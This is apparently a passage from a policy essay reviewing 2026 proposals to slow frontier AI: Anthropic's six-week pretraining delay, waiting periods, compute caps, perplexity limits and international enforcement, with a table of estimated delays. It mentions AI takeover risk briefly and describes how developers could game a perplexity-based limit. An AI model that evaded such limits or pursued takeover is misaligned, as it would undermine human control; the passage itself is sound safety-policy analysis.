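*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week measure will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress towards those capabilities will continue because Anthropic's other research does not stop during the six weeks. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group whose judgements Gan used. The table compares his estimate with the group's estimates for stronger measures, and its last row comes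 from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before models help with AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
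| 15% cap on computing power for improving AI | About a year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The estimates assume that companies apply the waits throughout this stage of AI development. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which these waits would not provide.

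However, Anthropic's six-week delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, rather than to postpone capabilities. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects. In Gan's scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would cut the hazard by about 28% in six weeks. Anthropic is making a much smaller change, but the safety work could still be worth far more than two or three days of delay.

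Larsen and Dean's cap is selective even within AI. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to improving capabilities from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. People would get more use out of existing AI, but more capable AI would arrive later. Larsen and Dean doubt that a one-year delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more lasting policy.

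Any such rule needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. Amodei's proposal to block models that are not safe enough is attractive because it would block none as long as safety keeps up, but officials would have to judge whether safety had kept up. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over such judgements, although he agrees that governments should have the power to block models.

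Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could appear to be within the limit.

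Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead other companies towards safer practices by staying ahead of them also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Both criticisms are good reasons to prefer binding rules to voluntary restraint, and Amodei himself is asking for legislation.

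Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and most of his proposals are for domestic law. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for many years without falling behind. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's larger plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

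A slowdown in one country might also slow its rivals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if the US slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, but China could still make progress of its own.

Enforcing an international agreement might not require anything like Bostrom's tags at first, because the most advanced AI needs large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. But if researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less computing power, inspectors would eventually have to monitor much smaller computers. The longer a slowdown lasted, the more its enforcement could resemble the surveillance that critics fear.
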